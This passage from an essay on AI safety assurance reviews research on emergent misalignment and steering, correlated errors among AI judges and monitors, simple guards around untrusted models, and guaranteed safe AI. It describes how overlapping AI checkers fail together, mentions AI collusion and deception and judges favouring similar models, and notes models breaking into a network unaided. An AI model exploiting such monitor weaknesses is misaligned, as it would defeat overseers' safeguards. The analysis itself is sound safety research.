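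Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by argument, drawing on published research, and ran no experiments. For example, they judged human feedback safe from collusion because all the ratings come from people and no small group has much influence on them. They judged it vulnerable to emergent misalignment because Betley and colleagues had produced the effect in models trained with human feedback. They also judged some techniques that nobody has used on a leading model, such as iterated amplification. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Their table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that the AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both.

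Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory", and its yes-or-no format limits it further. As with faults in separately written programs, a shared weakness does not always lead to shared failures. The table is therefore useful for choosing which combinations to test first, but it gives no estimate of how often any of them would fail.

Later experiments provide a check on the verdict that representation engineering could protect a model from emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial data. The researchers then pushed its internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty. Its honesty score rose above that of the original model, but it still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time with one version of the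 method and 20.8% with the other. Steering the model towards honesty also reduced other bad behaviour, so side effects can be favourable too.

Intervening during the harmful training worked better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one small set of internal patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero across 83 groups of test questions. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 3.6% of similar groups could still produce such answers. Dung and Mai's verdict therefore looks right for interventions during training but too generous for later ones.

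### When one AI checks another

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both cite defence in depth when describing their approach to safety, according to Dung and Mai. One layer is often another AI. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behave well, they could police the rest, as reliable institutions police unreliable people. But copies of one model may all misjudge the same input, much as two Waymo cars misjudged the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. Using different models would probably work better, if their mistakes differ enough.

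Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They started from an existing measure that corrects for accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, the similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for the probability each model gives to each answer.

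They applied the measure to 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when different companies had built them. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% correct and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. Both studies relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, and neither includes models from 2026.

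Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. People often disagree about these sentences themselves, but Kohli found about two effective votes again on a task where the judges chose the better of two answers.

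It might seem best to pick a checker from a different company, but accuracy can matter more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use what amounts to Littlewood and Miller's formula for the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Some invented error rates show what each part contributes:

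| Error rate of each model | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

The two correlations come from their experiments, in which they read 15 models' judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the judgements another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

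Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. If both answer yes only to the second, their answers are consistent and the test misses the shared error. The test can therefore show that two checkers fail together, but a clean result does not show that they fail independently.

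Layered AI safeguards may well help, but their independence is mostly an assumption. In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues wrote that the assumption that a model and its checker fail differently "is almost never tested". Goel and colleagues give an example from safety training. Researchers had proposed *unlearning*, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, as an extra safeguard alongside training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two had similar effects on the model's behaviour, so a developer who counted them as separate layers would overestimate the protection.

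### A simple check around an untrusted model

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) generalize their preference for guards outside the model into a rule that engineers should stop trying to make the model itself trustworthy.

Suppose an AI decides where to put the pallets on a cargo aircraft, which becomes hard to control if its load is too far forward or back. With 30 pallets and 30 positions, there are more than 10³² possible plans, and a good one also saves fuel and unloading time. Finding a good plan is hard, but checking its balance takes only a few sums. In a smaller example, the pallets weigh 2, 3 and 5 tonnes, and the positions are 5, 15 and 25 metres from the nose. The checker multiplies each weight by its distance from the nose, adds the results and divides by the total weight. This gives the load's balance point, which must lie between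 13.5 and 16.5 metres from the nose.

| Plan | At 5 m | At 15 m | At 25 m | Balance point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 tonnes | 3 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 18 m | Rejected |
| Second | 3 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 2 tonnes | 14 m | Accepted |

The checker can be a short conventional program, and engineers could prove that it never accepts an unbalanced plan. If it keeps rejecting the AI's plans, a person makes the plan. Nobody needs to understand the AI or estimate how often it is wrong, and the proof would still hold for a new version of the AI.

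The proof still assumes that the listed weights are correct and that the staff follow the plan. Someone also has to find each further hazard, such as batteries stowed next to something flammable, and give the checker a rule for it. But these are familiar problems, and conventional safety engineering tools apply to them.

The method stops helping when nobody can specify what to check. Suppose the airline also lets the AI answer customers, negotiate contracts and write software. No simple calculation shows whether an email is misleading or a contract is unwise. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify and hard to check for general-purpose agents. Some harms also come from correct answers, as when a model gives sound technical help to someone planning an attack. The guard then has to judge meaning and intent, so it will probably be another AI. Bloomfield and Rushby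 say such guards should differ from the systems they monitor and be demonstrably more reliable, but the studies of shared errors suggest both conditions will be hard to meet.

They also dismissed the threat from AGI as remote, which Byrnes would dispute. They wrote this in October 2025, before models had broken into the Zero Energy network without help. Their advice does not depend on this forecast, but it is harder to follow with more capable models, because a guard must have no flaws that a skilled attacker could exploit.

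### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would extend proof to an AI's effects on the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2023, and in 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues set out a framework called *guaranteed safe AI*. It requires a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves either that the specification holds in the model or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. The cargo checker is a tiny example whose model of the world consists of weights and distances.

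In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification will not work for the most serious threats in the near term, because proofs are about symbols and the necessary models of the world do not exist. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. But one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson's harder example is proving that a DNA sequence cannot harm people. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and an infection can affect it for years. Engineers would also need detailed data about the body's initial state.

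A reply published with the essay calls this a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, or AI hardware with a remote switch that provably works. The reply is right that such guarantees don't require a simulated human body. A synthesiser that compares every order with a list of forbidden sequences is much like the cargo checker, but it can't stop a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. Dickson also points out that a proof describes a design, so a buyer has to know that the actual machine matches it. The proposal includes hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it, which helps after delivery but doesn't rule out a manufacturing fault.

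Dickson also predicted that AI would not greatly help formal verification against serious threats until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Progress in 2026 has made part of this prediction out of date. AI has written proofs about 123 existing software libraries, and such proofs could close many of the security holes that a human or AI attacker would use. But Dickson had expected AI to get better at proving theorems and thought that models and specifications would remain the obstacle. The 2026 proofs fit that view because they rely on exact models of a processor and an operating system, which people designed and which have written rules. AI agents have also begun to build models, as in the work on the Python interpreter, but that was also a model of a program.

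Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. A verified operating system would limit what an AI could break into, but it wouldn't make the AI's advice honest.

Tegmark hopes to make it possible to prove that learned behaviour itself is correct. *Provably Safe AI* describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic method turned what it had learned into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds *any* numbers correctly, including those that were not in the training data. If this worked for larger systems, engineers could replace parts of a learned model with conventional software and apply the usual tools to them. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a short,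 exact specification, but nobody has one for giving good advice or running a company.

Tegmark would also make it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds, as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Drug companies get their bounds from tests rather than proofs, and they test a drug for a stated disease and dose on people who resemble its future patients. The equivalent for a general-purpose AI would be a separate bound for each stated use of each version of the model, based on tests that match that use.
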